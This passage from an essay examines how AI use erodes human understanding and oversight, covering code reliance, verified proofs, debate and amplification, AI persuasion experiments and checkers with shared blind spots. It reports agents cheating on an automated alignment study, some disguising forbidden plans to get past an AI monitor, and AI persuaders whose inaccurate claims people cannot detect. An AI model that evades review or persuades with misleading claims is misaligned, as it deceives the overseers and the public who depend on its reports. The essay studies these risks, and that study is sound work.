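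Storey also reports an objection that teams may not need this understanding, just as managers trust employees whose work they couldn't do themselves. But a manager who becomes suspicious can ask a second employee to check the work, so the comparison holds for AI only if someone independent can still check its code.

### Output and reliance

Output figures can look reassuring without measuring understanding. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) had risen to 2.09 times the baseline per developer. Teams accepted about the same share of these changes as before and later reversed about the same share.

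The constant reversal rate is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But the number of reversed changes also doubled, and a change counts as a success until somebody finds a reason to reverse it. The figures also don't measure how carefully anyone read the code. A reviewer who spends ten hours a week on 40 changes has 15 minutes for each. With 2.09 times as many changes, she has about seven, unless she works longer or gets help.

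Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The first figure doesn't quite measure reliance, because an engineer may study every line that Claude writes, or none. The second comes closer, because leading involves more than writing code, but people still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. To test comprehension, the company could plant errors in a sample of its merged code, as Oertel and colleagues did, and see whether the engineers responsible for the code find them.

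### Verified but not understood

People can sometimes be sure that a result is correct without understanding it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A mathematician who trusts Lean can know that a proof's conclusion holds without following the proof. She still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, because a program can correctly prove a theorem about the wrong definition. This check usually takes much less work than following the proof, and she can do it herself.

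Understanding a proof means knowing why the result is true, which may help a mathematician prove something else. Mathematicians have dealt with the difference between knowing that a result is true and knowing why since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand cases and proved that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem is useful even to people who don't find the proof illuminating. Understanding all 722 manuscripts may take too long. If a specialist needed two weeks to absorb each one, the whole set would take about 28 years.

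Mathematicians haven't lost control in any worrying sense if they can check results they don't understand. Checking proofs serves the same purpose as the independent water tests in the waterworks example. But checking requires a precise definition of success. Nobody can write a theorem stating that a budget is good for the people who live under it, and a computer that checks the budget against a list of targets verifies only that it meets them.

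### From individuals to societies

These results can't simply be added up to measure a society's understanding, which also depends on how knowledge is spread. Suppose a program has 100 parts and 20 engineers, and each engineer has a 20 per cent chance of being able to explain any given part. On average, there is about one part that nobody can explain. If each engineer's chance falls to 10 per cent, there are about twelve. Halving individual understanding makes the gap in collective understanding more than ten times as large. With 200 engineers, the same fall would hardly matter unless they all neglected the same parts, which they might if they all used the same AI.

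The experiments also test only half of the loop. They measure whether AI use reduces understanding, but not whether people with less understanding then use more AI. Tavantzis and colleagues consider this plausible for software developers, but say nobody has established it and call for a study that follows people over time. None of the studies measures leverage either.

A study that closed this gap would have to follow the same organisations for perhaps ten years, and include courts, regulators and auditors as well as companies. Twice a year, researchers would draw a random sample of recent decisions and ask the people responsible, working without AI, to explain them and find planted errors. They would also record what share of the work staff had delegated to AI. They would test whoever held each post at the time, because an organisation can lose understanding when one person retires.

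Low scores in one year followed by more delegation in the next would fit the loop, but a heavy workload could cause both. The researchers could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen teams regular time to work without AI. If those teams understood more and then chose to delegate less than the others, the loop would be real at least in those organisations.

To connect this with disempowerment, the researchers would also have to record how often objections from staff or citizens changed a decision, and how long it would take to replace the AI supplier. They could then see whether organisations that lose understanding also become harder to influence, and which happens first. Teams whose scores had fallen furthest could later receive the same practice time, with extra money for training. Recovery within a year or two would show that the loss was reversible. If scores stayed low,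 the researchers would have to find out why before calling the loss irreversible.

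## 2018 to 2026: AI explanations as a remedy and as a channel of disempowerment

Practice can restore skills that people have lost to AI, but it won't let them keep up with systems too large for anyone to learn. Since 2018, AI researchers have worked on another remedy, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. If it succeeds, people could regain some of the understanding they have lost to AI. It could also give whoever supplies the explanations considerable influence over what people conclude.

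### Judging one small step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In their example, a judge asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until neither side can add anything that would change her mind, without having to remember passports herself or compare every destination.

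Debate could also settle questions that no person could answer alone. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and its opponent thinks the figure is wrong. The first system has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and a human judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks it out. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check herself. This works only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong.

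Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge limited to quick calculations can normally verify an answer only if it comes with evidence she can check quickly. If two perfect debaters argued before her, she could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and human judges make mistakes.

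In practice, debate depends on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their only experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two agents revealed six pixels of a picture to argue over which handwritten digit it showed, and this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But the agents couldn't lie about the pixels. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim would hold for statements that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters better than them at persuasion and deception.

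*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method called amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones. Someone who has to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design could ask copies of an AI system about different parts and combine their answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a little more capable, so it can handle slightly harder subquestions in the next round. The person does nearly all the work at first but later mostly coordinates the copies.

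Amplification solved five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, almost as quickly as training on the correct answers did. However, a fixed program split up the questions in these experiments, so the results don't show that people could split up a question such as how to run an economy.

People learn little from either debate or amplification about how an AI system works. In debate, developers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, and users can later take the answer without seeing a debate. A system trained by amplification may reach its answers quite differently from the person who split up the questions. Both methods give people a reason to trust the answers, which may be all they need, as with the independent water tests in the waterworks example.

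### Debate with human judges

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultation. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

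A single adviser can hide evidence more easily than a debater can, because a debater has an opponent with a reason to point it out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an experiment by Michael and colleagues in which human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models don't. This is a problem for using debate on a large scale, because human time is expensive and Irving and colleagues expected that AI models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates.

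These tests also can't show what would happen with much more capable debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate succeeded most often, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Developers don't seem to rely on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reports finding no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces.

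### Delegates and forecasts

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with automated competitors. For example, a tenant's delegate might read a 600-page redevelopment plan overnight, notice that it takes away her right to return to her flat, and object before the deadline. She would gain influence over the plan without having to read it.

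A delegate can use only the rights a tenant already has. If tenants have no right to object, the delegate can tell her exactly how she will lose her home but can't do much to prevent it. She also has to be able to tell whether the objection reflects what she wants, which should be much easier than understanding the plan.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest investing in tools for bargaining and forecasting, including conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a decision goes ahead and get their money back if it doesn't. Suppose a contract pays £1 if unemployment exceeds 8 per cent in three years. It costs 60 pence if the bet is conditional on parliament passing an automation bill, and 35 pence if it is conditional on parliament rejecting the bill. Voters can see that traders consider high unemployment much more likely if the bill passes, without following any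 trader's reasoning.

The gap of 25 pence doesn't prove that the bill would cause unemployment, because parliament might be more likely to pass it during a recession. Traders can also bet only on something that people have decided to measure, which may be a bad proxy for what matters. But unlike most political arguments, the forecasts in the market that counted can eventually be checked against the outcome.

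Kulveit and colleagues warn that making it easier for people to influence institutions isn't enough. In a direct democracy, for instance, anything that distorted the culture would affect the government more directly. Similarly, an AI delegate that faithfully represents its owner will also represent any mistaken beliefs the owner has picked up from other AI systems.

### Using AI to repair AI

In a comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Carl Shulman argued that the intermediate stages of a slow failure are unstable. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and that people and AI would together largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine AI taking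 over the United States and China while Japan's systems stayed under human control.

Christiano didn't answer this comment directly. In the comment just before it, he had written that even if people fail to solve alignment, they will probably solve enough of it to avoid the most overt disasters for a long time and to build AI systems that defend them against others. He argued that most ways of corrupting a sensor leave hints at an intermediate stage that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. In a later remark that another commenter quoted, he said that power-seeking by misaligned AI is the main way the problem becomes locked in.

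The two disagreed less than it may seem, since Christiano thought the slow failure might last only about a year. They differed mostly on whether people would use that time well. Another commenter, SoerenMind, noted that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan would be most likely to work if people could check the systems' solutions, but then supervising AI would be fairly easy anyway.

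*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) partly supports Shulman. In this Anthropic study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, trained a model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

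Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. They did no better when they started from a human idea.

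A smaller test came closer to Shulman's scenario, in which people use one AI system to align a better one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

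All of this depended on tests that people had already built. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that the agents need a measure of a fault before they can work on reducing it. The dangerous manipulation in Christiano's story is a fault that nobody has measured.

The study also shows how people might keep track of automated research. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. The agents wrote 1,601 papers, which would take one person about twenty working weeks to read at half an hour each.

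Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The true number may be higher, because the model could miss the same problems in review that it missed while doing the research.

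### Influence through explanation

An adviser can steer people's judgement without telling them anything false. Suppose a bill would have five effects that a voter wants and five that she wants even more to avoid. If an AI adviser clearly explains only the first five, she knows more about the bill than before but is more likely to vote against her own interests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had.

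The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated subject.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
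| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

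The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. AI systems limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

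Persuasive skill doesn't by itself show that people have lost understanding, since someone who changes her mind after hearing thirty relevant facts may understand the issue better. AI's effect on policy ratings also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who rated the policies again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

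More worryingly, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. People who can't tell whether an explanation has informed or misled them have little reason to look for a second opinion, and chatbot users often accept wrong answers anyway.

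These participants heard only one side, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. An equally fast AI opponent might have exposed the inaccurate claims, or it might have doubled what people had to read without making it easier to check. Short statements like those in Irving and colleagues' game might help, since AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write short, slow messages.

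Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could influence public disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning people may find it harder to tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and behaviour.

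### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Asking several AI advisers gives little protection if they all make the same mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this may happen because AI systems share training data, training methods or even weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. One co-author is Irving, who had proposed debate eight years earlier.

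Suppose five AI checkers review the same plans, and each misses 20 per cent of the serious problems. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given problem is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, so about three of 10,000 problems get through. Now suppose each checker still misses 20 per cent, but half of its misses come from a blind spot they all share. All five then miss the same 10 per cent of the problems, so about 1,000 get through.

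Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would leave the figure at about 1,000. Adding one independent checker would cut it to about 400, even if that checker missed 40 per cent of problems, twice as many as the others. A less accurate checker from an unrelated source can therefore help more than any number of excellent checkers from the same source.

People can't find the blind spot by comparing the five reports, because the reports agree. They could plant 100 known problems in the plans and count how many all five checkers miss. The count would almost certainly be zero if the checkers were independent, and about ten with the shared blind spot. But the test only works if somebody thinks to plant the kinds of problem that fall in the blind spot.

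Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a human reviewer is the ideal independent checker of AI work. First, training on human approval makes AI better at producing work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Second, AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a research agent might write a test for scheming and choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

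### When an AI explanation helps

People gain from an AI explanation when checking it is easier than producing it. This is true of the prime numbers and of mathematical results with a computer-checked proof. It is less true of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether a large collection of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. Even a simple check needs testing, because the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly.

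A second source of explanations helps only if it doesn't miss the same things as the first. This matters for debate because Irving and colleagues planned to train systems by having them debate copies of themselves. Two copies can disagree and still both overlook the same fact. Debaters from different developers would be safer, though not if both had learned from the same data.

All available advisers share some errors, which people can discover only by comparing the advice with what happens. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and then a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety can rely on this kind of correction, because a system wrongly judged safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the mistake. For ordinary advice, people could record an adviser's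 forecasts and compare them with figures the adviser can't influence. The auditors in Christiano's 2021 story failed people partly because nobody could test their warnings this way.

People also need the leverage to change supplier, which an explanation can't give them. Suppose a benefits office has an AI assistant that wrongly tells 8 per cent of applicants that they aren't eligible. An applicant who discovers this is no better off if she still has to use the assistant. If she can switch to one that a charity provides, and the office has to accept the applications it prepares, she can get her money before anyone fixes the first assistant.

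The same goes for delegates. If the tenant in the earlier example can dismiss her delegate and take her records to another, the delegate's supplier has a reason to serve her well. If the delegate comes with the flat and the landlord pays for it, it might explain the redevelopment plan clearly but leave out page 412.
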